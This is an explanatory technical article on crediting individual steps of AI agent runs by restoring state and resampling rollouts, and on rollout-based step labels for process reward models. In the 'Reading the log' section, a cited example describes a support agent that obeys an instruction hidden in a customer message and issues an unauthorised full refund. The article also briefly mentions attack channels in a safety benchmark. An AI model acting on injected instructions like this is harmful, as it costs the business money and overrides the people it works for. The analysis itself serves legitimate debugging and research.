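# Measuring an agent step's causal effect by resampling what follows it

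## Crediting one step when only the final outcome is scored

Resampling is a way to test whether one step in an AI agent's run changed how the run ended. The investigator goes back to just before the step, starts some copies of the agent that keep it and others that do something else, runs them all to the end, and compares how often each group succeeds. An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task over many turns. In each turn, the model issues a command or tool call, software executes it and returns the output, and the model produces its next command based on everything so far.

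The question of how much each step contributed to an outcome is older than language models. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, call it the *credit assignment problem*. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) quotes Marvin Minsky's 1961 description of it as distributing credit for a success "among the many decisions that were involved". An agent makes many decisions in a run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts agent runs at ten to more than a hundred turns, and cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes).

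### One failed run

A much shorter run shows the difficulty. Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report that a program rejects 29 February as an invalid date. The agent opens the report (step 1), lists the files (2) and searches for the date check (3). The search turns up two files with nearly the same function, one current and one left over from an older version. The agent opens the old one (4), reads the function, finds a faulty leap-year rule, corrects it and tidies the code around it (5 to 8). It then mistypes the test command and gets an error message (9). It retypes the command correctly and runs the leftover tests for the old file, which pass (10). It writes a summary (11) and declares the task finished (12). The project's real test suite, which covers only the current file, then fails, so the run scores 0.

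The *trajectory* is the full record of this run: the task, the twelve steps, their outputs and the final 0. A *step* is whatever unit the investigator chooses to alter. Here it is one command, but in other work it is a single token, a sentence of written reasoning or a message to another agent. A step's *prefix* is everything before it in the trajectory, so the prefix of step 4 is the bug report, steps 1 to 3 and their outputs.

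The score of 0 applies to the whole trajectory, so it counts equally against step 3, which was a sensible search, step 4, and step 9, which was clumsy but possibly harmless. Costs are easier to divide, since a developer can assign tokens and tool fees to each step but can measure usefulness only for the whole task, as Liu and Li (2026) observe in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*.

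Training on such scores has the same difficulty. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way of training reasoning models, the trainer runs a task several times and credits each run with its own score minus the group's average. If two of eight runs pass, the average is 0.25, and every token of a failed run receives −0.25, whether it belongs to a good search or a bad choice of file. Zhang considers this crude but workable for a single stretch of reasoning, and much less workable over dozens of turns. Several newer methods try to credit individual steps. *AttnSR* (2026), for instance, keeps the final reward and adds positive or negative rewards at intermediate steps.

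### Reading the log

The obvious response is for a developer, or a second language model acting as a judge, to read the log of all twelve steps and mark the mistakes. In this run the reader would very likely stop at step 9, because it shows an error message. Step 4 looks fine, because the agent searched for a function and opened a file that contains it.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts conventional programs, which throw an exception at the point of failure, with agents, which can fail silently because of an early decision whose consequences surface many steps later. An investigator can also blame a step that comes too late in the run. In *Causal Agent Replay*, a small single-author preprint, Shah (2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues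 the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issues the refund stands out, but it only carries out the decision the agent made one step earlier.

Model judges have done badly at naming the step responsible for a failure. Shah gives their best accuracy as about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. *AgenTracer*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that reasoning models' accuracy at attributing agent failures is generally below 10%. Both figures are for models from 2025 or earlier. Newer judges may well do better, although *Who&When Pro*, a later and much larger benchmark, points out that failures get subtler as agents get more capable. Some of the error may also lie in the answer key, because two competent analysts can reasonably blame different steps of the same run.

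A better reader would not solve the underlying problem, because a completed log contains only what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based on a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They cite MAST, a catalogue of fourteen ways multi-agent systems fail, which reports that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". A flaw that also appears in successful runs may still have caused a particular failure, but its presence in the log does not establish that.

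Pakhomov and Nijkamp also report an analysis of their own that went wrong. Using ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs for testing safety, they examined which channel had delivered the malicious content in the runs where an attack succeeded. Responses from online services accounted for 84.9% of these runs, but services were also the channel in 84.6% of the labelled task pairs, so the high share doesn't show that attacks through services succeed more often. After adjustment for the type of behaviour and attack, the odds ratio between services and local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are compatible with an effect in either direction or none.

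More logs do not necessarily help either. Zhang proves this with a small example. In a concrete version of it, routing software gives an agent tool A whenever a server is busy and tool B whenever it is idle, each half the time. The logs omit the server's state, and every run succeeds. If A works in both states but B would have failed when the server was busy, A is better by half a success per run on average. If B works in both states but A would have failed when the server was idle, B is better by the same amount. Both cases produce identical logs, so without further assumptions, no analysis of the text, the tool used and the outcome can tell them apart, however many runs it covers.

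### Policy, rollout and value

Whether step 4 mattered depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is partly random when the agent is a language model. At each point the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. When the *sampling temperature* is near zero, the software almost always draws the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it draws less likely tokens more often. The model and its sampling settings together make up the *policy*, a probability distribution over next steps given a prefix. Given the same prefix, the same policy may open the old file in one run and the current file in the next.

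A *rollout* is one continuation that the policy produces from a chosen point to the end of the task, together with its score. The *value* of a point is the expected outcome if the policy continues from there, and the average over K rollouts estimates it:

estimated value = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

where R₁ is the score of the first rollout, and so on. When the only scores are 0 and 1, this is simply the share of rollouts that pass.

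Suppose, with invented numbers for the date bug, that the policy opens the current file 70% of the time when resampled from the prefix of step 4. It then passes 90% of the time. If it opens the old file, it passes only 10% of the time, when it happens to notice the mistake later. The value just before step 4 is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The recorded step opened the old file, so the value just after it is 0.1. The step lowered the expected outcome by 0.56, a number that does not appear in the log. This effect also depends on the policy. A stronger model that usually noticed the second file would have a higher value after the same step, so the same choice would lower its expected outcome by less.

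### Credit as a prediction

Some training methods assign credit to steps without running anything again, by *redistributing* the final reward over the earlier steps. The classic example is *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which trains a recurrent neural network on completed episodes to predict the final return from the sequence so far. In the paper's preferred variant, a step's credit is the prediction after it minus the prediction before it. If the predictor gives 0.66 after step 3 and 0.10 after step 4, step 4 receives −0.56, and a step that leaves the prediction unchanged receives nothing. *RUDDER* proves that redistributing reward within an episode leaves the best policy unchanged, so long as the total stays the same. It also shows that ideal credit is, on average, the difference between consecutive *Q-values*. A Q-value is the expected return after a given action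 in a given state, so rollouts can estimate it directly.

The trained predictor may be far from the ideal because it learns from episodes as they happened, so it can pick up the same associations that mislead a reader of logs. If mistyped commands occur mostly in runs that are failing anyway, the prediction may drop at step 9 even though the typo did no damage. An intervention can test this by changing the step, continuing the run from there, and checking whether the outcomes change as the credit implies.

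Li and colleagues argue that learned return predictors, including RUDDER, have a related weakness, which is that they mix the agent's influence with chance. In their toy task, the first move leads to one of two branches. On one branch the last move decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, and on the other a coin toss decides regardless of the last move. A sound method should give the last move on the coin-toss branch no credit. Only their own method and the ordinary *advantage* (the Q-value of an action minus the value of the state before it) did so in their comparison. For a policy that moves at random, however, the average reward is 0.5 on both branches, so the advantage gives the first move no credit either. Li and colleagues count this as a fault because one branch leaves room for skill. Whether it is a fault seems to depend on what the credit is for.

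Some evidence suggests that redistributed credit can come close to measured values. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), from the group behind RUDDER, adapt the idea to written reasoning, using the language model's own probabilities for a reference answer and solution instead of a separate predictor. The resulting credit correlates relatively well with rollout estimates, especially towards the end of a trace, where they think the rollout estimates may themselves be more precise. They treat rollouts as the unbiased standard and reject them for fine-grained use during training only because they require too much computation.

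Other methods use a judge's opinion as the signal. In *AgentEvolver* (2025), a language model labels each step GOOD or BAD, and the trainer converts the labels to +1 and −1 and combines them with the outcome reward. Such signals may improve training even if they are wrong about which steps caused the outcome. Zhang classes both judges and learned predictors as proxies until they are calibrated against an intervention or a continuation. Liu and Li also rank re-execution with an altered event above proxies and above evidence about which information fed into which decision.

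### The basic procedure

The intervention itself is short to state:

1. Choose a step, and choose the alternative to compare it with.
2. Restore the run to the point just before the step, including the text the model had received and the state of the files and programs it was working on.
3. Form two branches from that point. Execute the recorded step in one and the alternative in the other.
4. Let the same policy continue to the end of the task K times from each branch.
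5. Score every rollout by the rule that scored the original run.
6. Subtract the average score of the alternative branch from the average score of the branch that keeps the step. The result estimates the *step effect*.
7. Report an interval around it, to show how far chance in the rollouts could have moved the figure.

Suppose the alternative to step 4 is a *redraw*, in which the investigator discards the step and the policy generates it again from the same prefix. With K = 20 rollouts per branch, suppose 2 pass with the recorded step and 13 pass with the redraw. The estimated effect is 0.10 − 0.65 = −0.55, with a 95% interval from about −0.73 to −0.25. If 1 of 20 rollouts passes in each branch at step 9, the estimate is 0, with an interval from about −0.19 to 0.19. The conspicuous typo at step 9 had no detectable effect, though 20 rollouts per branch cannot exclude a modest one.

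The branch that keeps the step needs its own rollouts, even though the recorded run already ended in 0, because that 0 is a single draw. Suppose the investigator redraws step 2, the harmless listing of files, and about two thirds of the rollouts pass. Compared with the recorded 0, step 2 appears as responsible for the failure as step 4. But the rollouts pass because everything after step 2 is also redrawn, including the choice of file. Rollouts that keep step 2 and continue from there pass at about the same rate, so the apparent effect disappears when they are used as the baseline. Shah compares each redraw with the observed run, which creates this problem, and handles it by assigning responsibility to the latest step whose interval still excludes zero, the last point at which deciding again would rescue the run.

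One rescued run is weak evidence that the replacement helped. *CausalFlow* (2026) defines a successful intervention on a failed run as one that replaces a step, re-executes everything after it and changes the verifier's score from 0 to 1. If the policy passes two times in three from step 2 onwards, a single rerun will often pass whatever the replacement was.

Zhang sets out when the difference in step 6 is an unbiased estimate. Both branches must start from the same effective state, and both steps must be possible there and mean the same thing. The continuations must share the same policy, stopping point, scoring rule and treatment of randomness. In practice, the alternative step must be stated, because a redraw and a hand-written correction can give different effects for the same step. There must also be enough rollouts for the interval to be narrower than the effect in question. Finally,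 the state must be restored faithfully, which is easier to assume than to check. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several methods that re-run agents from an intermediate point, but none that reported a measured rate of agreement between the restored run and the original.

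## What the altered step is compared with

The size of a step's effect depends on the alternative as much as on the recorded step. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Direct Advantage Estimation* when defining the effect of an action in reinforcement learning. They started from a standard statistical definition, the outcome under one treatment minus the outcome under another. But an agent usually has more than two actions available, so it is unclear which should count as the other treatment. They chose to compare an action with "what would have happened normally". Other comparisons are just as legitimate, and they can give the same step an effect of a different size or even the opposite sign.

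Suppose an agent needs a sales figure and can look it up with tool A or tool B. Given the prefix, the policy picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Runs succeed 80% of the time after A and 30% of the time after B, so the value before the choice is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. In the recorded run, the agent picked A.

### Four comparisons

The simplest comparison is between keeping the step and redrawing it, which measures the step against what the agent usually does. Keeping A gives 0.80 and a redraw gives 0.65, so the effect is 0.15. This is the advantage, Q minus V. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for steps in mathematical solutions as the average score of rollouts started just after a step minus the average score of rollouts started just before it. If the agent had picked B, the effect would have been 0.30 − 0.65 = −0.35. Weighted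 by how often the policy picks each tool, the two effects cancel (0.7 × 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.35 = 0), and Pan and colleagues note that advantages always average to zero in this way.

An investigator can instead compare the step with a *different* step, by ignoring the redraws that repeat it. In the example the only different step is B, so the effect of A is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. A line of algebra links this to the redraw. If p is the probability that the policy picks A, then

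Q(A) − V = Q(A) − [p × Q(A) + (1 − p) × Q(other)] = (1 − p) × [Q(A) − Q(other)]

and here 0.15 = 0.3 × 0.50. The factor 1 − p matters most for steps that the policy almost always takes. If the agent picked A 99% of the time, the effect against a redraw would fall to 0.005. Even if every run with A succeeded and every run without it failed, the effect would be only 0.01, because the redraw would nearly always bring A back.

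Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in their mathematical solutions had little or no advantage. The advantage alone cannot show whether such a step was unimportant or was indispensable but nearly certain to come up again. For this reason, *Thought Anchors* (2025) compares sentences of written reasoning with dissimilar ones.

The same redraws can serve both comparisons. Out of 20, about 14 will give A again and 6 will give B, and the investigator can average those 6 separately. This works poorly for a step with p = 0.99, since 20 redraws will usually contain no alternative. Dividing the redraw effect by 1 − p doesn't solve this, because it also multiplies the noise by 100.

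A third option is for the investigator, or another model, to choose the replacement. Suppose a developer knows of a tool C that the policy never picks, and runs succeed 95% of the time after it. Compared with C, the effect of A is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, so A looks like a mistake even though it looked good compared with the agent's usual choices. *CausalFlow* uses chosen replacements to search for repairs.

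In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compare a replacement action with the original to test how well models diagnose other agents' failures. A model reads a failed run from a simulated retailer's back office, picks one step and writes one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times after the replacement and five times after its own original action. The score is the pass rate after the replacement minus the pass rate after the original, so a positive score means the replacement helped. In one run of 44 steps, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine of thirteen models rewrote that email, and four or five of each model's five continuations passed, compared with one of five after the original email. The other four models picked earlier steps, and their scores ranged from −60 to +60 points. Because the score depends on both the step and the replacement, a low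 score may mean only that the replacement was poor.

The remaining comparison removes an old step from the history but keeps the later steps. Suppose the agent called A, copied the sales figure into its notes and carried on for ten more steps. After those ten steps, the investigator deletes the call to A and its output, leaves the notes alone and lets the agent continue. The deletion will probably change very little because the figure is still in the notes, even though using B in place of A would have lowered the success rate by 0.50. A step that was essential when the agent took it can be redundant ten steps later, so this comparison tests only whether the agent still needs the text of the step.

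Deleting a step and letting the agent continue from the prefix is the same as redrawing the step. The prefix is unchanged, so the agent still calls A 70% of the time and succeeds 65% of the time. Even if the redrawn step begins differently, the deleted content may return. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later.

### The reference distribution and the protocol

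Zhang puts comparisons of this kind into one formula:

Δ(q; ρ) = E[ R(run with a) − R(run with a′) | same state before the step, a′ drawn from q, ρ ]

In this notation, a is the recorded step, a′ is the alternative, R is the score and E is the average over all the randomness in the runs. The *reference distribution* q gives the probability of each alternative. The *protocol* ρ covers everything after the step: which policy continues the run, when the run stops, how it is scored and how the branches handle randomness. The effect depends on both q and ρ, so "the effect of step 4" is incomplete unless both are specified.

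In the tool example, four choices of q give four different effects for A. The uniform choice follows *Causal policy ranking* (2021), which compares an action with one drawn from a random policy.

| Reference distribution q | Expected success of the alternative | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own choice (redraw) | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| The policy's choice, excluding A | 0.30 | +0.50 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.55 | +0.25 |
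| Always C | 0.95 | −0.15 |

Removing an old step doesn't fit in the table, because the altered unit is then the text the agent reads when making a later decision.

Zhang's restored-state result is that the average difference between the branches is an unbiased estimate of Δ under the conditions given with the basic procedure (one starting state, two steps that are possible there, one protocol). In a log, the agent chooses the step, and whatever led it to choose A may also have affected the outcome. In a restored run, the investigator sets the step and both branches start from the same circumstances, so the situation favours neither branch. The expected score of the first branch is then the expected outcome after a, that of the second is the expected outcome after a draw from q, and the difference between them is Δ. Averaging K pairs does not change the expectation, so even a single pair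 gives an unbiased estimate, though with scores of 0 and 1 that estimate can only be −1, 0 or 1.

The result also requires the investigator to draw the tested steps from a declared population. Testing only steps from failed runs gives the average effect in failed runs, which may be quite different from the average over all runs. An investigator who works from logs, without restoring the run to an earlier state, needs stronger assumptions. The original step and its alternative must both occur in comparable situations, and in those situations the agent's choice between them must be unrelated to how the run would have gone with either one.

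In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the special case in which the alternative is redrawn from the policy, independently of the recorded step. The expected difference is then exactly Q minus V. Both they and Zhang let the two branches share random numbers, provided that each branch on its own keeps its proper distribution. Sharing affects only the noise. In the tool example, 70% of redraws pick A again, and two independent rollouts after A disagree 32% of the time by chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). With perfectly shared randomness, those pairs would always agree, and the expected effect would still be 0.15.

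### Who continues the run

The continuing policy is part of ρ, so changing the model can change the effect. In a redraw, the model also supplies the alternative, which gives it a second way to change the effect. Suppose a newer model picks A 95% of the time but succeeds as often as the old one after either tool. The effect of A against B is still 0.50, but the effect of A against a redraw drops from 0.15 to 0.025.

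The new model may also be better or worse at finishing the task. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) studied this for mathematical reasoning in *Rewarding Progress*, using one model to write the steps and another, which they call the *prover*, to complete the solution. A very strong prover reaches the right answer from almost any step, even one that merely restates the question, and a very weak prover fails from every step, so neither can be used to tell the steps apart. They conclude that a useful prover must succeed more often from some steps than from others. It may even be weaker than the model that wrote the steps.

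A more capable continuation can shrink the measured difference between tools A and B on an easy task and widen it on a hard one. Suppose the extra ability comes from giving the continuation several independent attempts, and it succeeds if any of them does. On the easy task, A beats B by 0.50 with one attempt, by 0.24 with four (success rates of nearly 1.00 and 0.76), and by less than 0.01 with sixteen. On the harder task, where single attempts succeed 8% of the time after A and 3% after B, eight attempts widen the gap from 0.05 to 0.27.

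How much this matters depends on the task. Pan and colleagues describe a task in which every action earns an immediate reward and doesn't affect what follows. An action's Q-value still depends on how well the agent acts later, but its advantage does not, because later rewards appear in both terms and cancel. They also found that advantages were more stable than Q-values during training on a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They expect no such stability when actions lead to completely different branches. Runs by tool-using agents seem closer to that case, since opening one file rather than another can change everything the agent does next.

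### Total and direct effects

In the comparisons with a redraw, a different step or a chosen replacement, everything after the altered step can change in response. An agent that got a strange figure from B might then call A after all, and the estimate includes that recovery. Statisticians call an effect that includes these later responses the *total effect*. A *direct effect* excludes whatever a step does through later steps, which the investigator keeps as they were.

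Removing an old step while keeping the later ones measures something closer to a direct effect. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which tunes how agents manage their context, keeps the executed steps fixed, edits only the context available to the model at one decision, and compares samples from the original and edited contexts. It avoids rerunning the whole task because a rerun takes a lot of resources and may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

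Liang and colleagues hold even more fixed. They mask selected words in a prompt, leave the model's stored response exactly as it was, and compute

ΔF = log-probability of the response with the words − log-probability of the response without them

A ΔF of 2 means that the response is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable with the words present. ΔF doesn't measure whether the response succeeded. If the response was wrong, the highest-scoring words may be the ones that caused the error.

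Total and direct effects suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to disable tool B needs the total effect, which includes the agent's recoveries. A developer who wants to trim old tool outputs from a long context needs the direct effect of removing that text while the rest of the context stays the same. But holding later steps fixed can leave a history that no real run would produce, such as a note quoting a figure that no tool returned, and the model may respond to that inconsistency.

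Shah acknowledges that resampling the later steps measures a total effect, and suggests that isolating the direct effect requires common random numbers across branches. Sharing random numbers would not be enough, because by Zhang's result it changes the variance of the estimate but not the quantity being estimated. The investigator would also have to hold the later steps fixed.

### Why the recorded outcome is a bad baseline

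Total effects become misleading when an investigator compares redraws with the one outcome in the log, as the harmless file listing in the date bug showed. Suppose a run has two decisions. Step 1 has no influence on anything, and step 2 goes wrong 40% of the time, which makes the run fail. In the recorded run, step 2 went wrong. If the investigator redraws step 1 and lets the agent continue, step 2 is redrawn as well, so 60% of the rollouts pass. Step 1 therefore appears to account for 60 percentage points of failure, and redrawing step 2 gives the same figure.

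Running rollouts in both branches corrects this error. If the investigator keeps step 1 and lets the agent continue, 60% of the runs pass, the same share as after a redraw, so the effect of step 1 is zero. If the investigator keeps the bad step 2, no run passes, so its effect is 0 − 0.60 = −0.60.

Over all runs, good and bad, the average outcome after a step equals its Q-value, so a single recorded outcome minus the value is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the advantage. Zhang describes the *VinePPO* estimate in this form, although Kazemnejad and colleagues define it as the difference between two rollout averages. Picking a run because it failed introduces bias, since every run picked that way has a score of 0, including runs that had a good chance of success but were unlucky.

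Canale and Soulis measured this error in 62 failed runs by restoring a randomly chosen step and replaying the agent's own action. The continuations passed 27.7% of the time, so comparing them with the recorded failures would have shown a 27.7-point effect for an intervention that changed nothing. When they instead compared the continuations with a second set of replays from the same steps, which they call a *paired placebo*, the effect was −0.6 points, with an interval from −2 to 0. The baseline also has to come from the step being altered. When they replayed the agent's action just before its first irreversible one, the same runs passed only 3.5% of the time, partly because Canale and Soulis had selected runs with a low pass rate at that point.

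A baseline of 0 also hides harm, because no change can score lower than a failed run. In the run with the incomplete email, one model changed the refund amount one step earlier, and none of the five continuations passed. Three of five passed with the original refund, so the change probably did harm, though five rollouts per branch are limited evidence. Comparing the change with the recorded failure would not show this, because both score 0.

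Shah keeps the recorded outcome as the baseline. His remedy, the *point-of-commitment* rule, is to blame the latest step whose interval still excludes zero. In the two-step example, the rule correctly passes over step 1 and picks step 2. It also found the right step when Shah tested it on an artificial three-step process in which the middle step decides the outcome.

The rule does less well when a run can still succeed after a bad step. Suppose the agent picks tool B and the run fails. If that choice is redrawn, 65% of runs succeed, and if B is kept and the next step is redrawn, 30% still do. With 20 rollouts, both intervals would normally exclude zero, so the rule attributes the failure to the next step or a later one, even though choosing B lowered the expected outcome by 0.35.

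The step that the rule identifies as the cause of the failure also depends on the number of rollouts. In the date bug, runs still passed 10% of the time after the agent had opened the wrong file. If 2 of 20 rollouts pass, a bootstrap interval (computed by repeatedly resampling the observed scores) includes zero, and the rule picks the step that opened the file. If 20 of 200 pass, the interval excludes zero, and the rule picks a later step.

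Running rollouts in both branches avoids these difficulties and gives each step an effect of its own, but testing a single step then requires a second set of rollouts. An investigator who tests every step doesn't need the extra set, because keeping step 4 and letting the agent continue is the same experiment as redrawing step 5, provided that the recorded output of step 4 stays in the history. The redraws that Shah's method already runs would therefore supply the missing baselines, and the investigator would only have to subtract neighbouring averages. The point of commitment is still useful in practice because it marks the last moment at which a second try could have saved the run, which may be a sensible place for a human approval.

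Another possible remedy, described in the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to infer the random influences behind a recorded run, change one action and replay the rest with the same influences. In the two-step example, step 2 would go wrong again and step 1 would correctly get no blame. With language models, however, the random numbers stop corresponding to the same decisions once the two branches contain different text, and Shah leaves this as future work.

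### Adding up the steps of a run

Effects against a redraw add up over a run. In the failed run with tool B, the value starts at 0.65, falls to 0.30 after the choice of B and ends at 0. The changes are −0.35 and −0.30, which sum to −0.65. In a successful run with A, they are +0.15 and +0.20, which sum to +0.35. In both cases the sum is the outcome minus the starting value. With V₀ for the value at the start, V₁ for the value after the first step and so on, every value in between cancels:

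(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (R − Vₙ₋₁) = R − V₀

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive this for any trajectory from any policy, as long as the environment is deterministic. When tool results are random, the sum needs an extra term for luck. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment's state.

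The total effect of the steps therefore depends on how hard the task was for the agent. In a failed run, the effects add up to −0.95 if the agent normally solves the task 95% of the time, but only −0.10 if it solves it 10% of the time. Estimated values cancel in the sum just as true ones do, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual effects are correct. If the rollouts after step 4 overstate the value there by 0.1, step 4 gains 0.1 and step 5 loses it. Effects measured against a different step or a chosen replacement need not add up to this total. In the failed run, choosing B scores −0.50 against A, and adding the −0.30 lost afterwards gives −0.80, which is more than the 0.65 the agent had to lose.

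## Rollouts as labels for reasoning steps and as training signals

The averages that measure a step's effect in one run can also help train models. They can serve as labels for training a second model to score the steps of a written solution, or as signals that set how strongly training reinforces each step. Most of this work is on mathematics, where a solution is a single text without tool calls and software can check the final answer against a known one.

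### How Math-Shepherd labels a step

A *process reward model* scores every step of a solution, while an *outcome reward model* gives the whole solution one score. Training a process reward model requires *process labels*, which are scores for individual steps. Early projects paid people to write them, which was expensive for difficult mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used rollouts instead. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Their procedure has five parts:

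1. A model writes a solution to a problem with a known answer.
2. Software splits the solution into steps.
3. From the end of each step, a language model called the *completer* finishes the solution N times.
4. Software compares each final answer with the known one.
5. The step receives a *hard label* of 1 if any of the N answers is correct and 0 otherwise, or a *soft label* equal to the share of correct answers.

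If three of eight completions are correct, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Math-Shepherd used N = 8 and a completer with 7 billion parameters to label about 170,000 solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 270,000 solutions to competition problems from MATH.

They then trained a process reward model on the hard labels and used it to pick the best of 256 candidate solutions. On 500 MATH problems, a 67-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 47.0% this way, compared with 45.4% for a majority vote and 45.3% for an outcome reward model. Reinforcement learning with the process reward model raised a smaller model, Mistral-7B, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% when an outcome reward model supplied the reward. These models date from 2023, but other groups went on using the labelling procedure.

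The hard label is crude. If a share p of completions succeeds from a given step, the chance that the step receives the good label is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ:

| Completions that succeed | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | more than 99% |

With eight completions, the rule has a 57% chance of labeling a step good even if that step makes nine in ten completions fail. It also has a 66% chance of labeling a correct step bad when the problem is so hard that only 5% of completions succeed even after flawless work.

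Sampling more completions per step reduces false negatives but increases false positives, because with a large enough N every step from which success is possible counts as good. Math-Shepherd found signs of this by comparing its labels with human labels for 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and N = 4, the hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell as N increased, which the paper attributes to false positives. Soft labels continued to get closer to the human labels as N increased, but reward models trained on them performed about as well as those trained on hard labels.

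### What the label measures

A soft label estimates the value just after a step, with the completer as the policy. It does not measure whether the step is correct, even when N is very large.

A strong completer can repair a mistake. If a solution contains "3 × 12 = 35", some completions will redo the multiplication and reach the right answer, so the faulty step gets a good label. A weak completer can fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it. A right answer can also follow from wrong reasoning. For example, simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gives 1/4, which happens to be correct. Every completion from that step will probably end in the right answer, so the step gets a perfect label.

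The label also reflects the chance of success after a step, not how much the step changed that chance. After a fatal mistake, all later steps get labels near 0, however sound they are, and on an easy problem even useless steps get labels near 1. Subtracting the previous step's soft label would give the step's effect. If the completer is also the model that wrote the solution, this is the effect relative to redrawing the step.

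The quality of the labels therefore depends heavily on the completer. Math-Shepherd found that larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones, and that labels were markedly worse when the completer's training data left out the questions behind the 160 test steps. It inferred that a completer should learn the questions in advance. That would help the completer finish correct partial solutions, but if it has already learned the answer, it may also produce that answer after a wrong step.

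### Rollout labels against judges and human labels

The most thorough test of these labels comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) first used the Math-Shepherd method on a larger scale, with about 500,000 problems, six to eight solutions per problem and eight completions per step. They discarded all steps after the first one labeled 0, so sound steps that followed a fatal mistake did not enter the training data as errors.

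The resulting model was poor at finding mistakes. It scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The same base model scored 56.5 after training on PRM800K, a smaller set of human step labels. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues then labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a language model that judged each step by reading it. Only the labels differ in this comparison, so it is cleaner than the one with human labels, which belong to a different and smaller set of solutions.

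| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Humans | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels did best on the easy GSM8K problems and far worse than the others on the two olympiad-level sets, partly because the model trained on them rejected many correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, while the model trained on judge labels accepted 97.1%. This would be expected if completions from correct steps often fail on hard problems, because many correct steps in the training data would then be labeled as wrong.

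The models also missed errors in solutions that still reached the right answer. ProcessBench includes 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four problem sets, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. When the team manually checked correct answers from one of its own 7-billion-parameter models, a substantial share had a flawed derivation, and the share was larger for harder problems.

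The ranking reversed when the models had to choose the best of eight solutions. Average accuracy was 65.9% with rollout labels, 65.3% with judge labels and 64.9% with human labels, though a simple majority vote beat all three at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that this test checks only whether the final answer is right, which is what a model trained on rollout labels learns to predict. The differences are small, but the explanation also fits the Math-Shepherd team's earlier finding that its automatic labels outperformed PRM800K on MATH, because that team also measured how well models chose among answers.

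It also affects how the step scores should be combined. A score based on rollouts already estimates the chance of final success, so multiplying the scores counts the same risks repeatedly. Multiplying would be reasonable if each score were the probability that one step is correct. Zhang and colleagues found that for models trained on rollout labels, the last step's score alone worked better than the product or minimum of all the scores.

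To deal with the noise, they use *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge locate the first error in the same place. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A model trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

In a larger set, hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The more successful completions a step needed to be labeled good, the worse the results became. Requiring only one probably works best because a stricter rule would mark even more correct steps on hard problems as errors.

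With filtered data, the team's 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and its 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that simply read the solutions, scored 87.9, so already in early 2025 it was better at finding mathematical errors than any of the process reward models in the comparison. This is consistent with the poor record of judges on agent runs, because a line of algebra can often be checked in isolation, while the effect of opening a particular file depends on what happens later.

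A few months later, *R-PRM* (2025) still described rollout labels as compute-intensive, biased and noisy. It said that combining them with a judge reduced the noise, but that good step-level data remained scarce.

### From the vine method to VinePPO

The difference between a step's value and its correctness is a problem for a model meant to find errors. It matters much less in reinforcement learning, where the relevant quantity is how much a step changed the chance of success, which rollouts measure.

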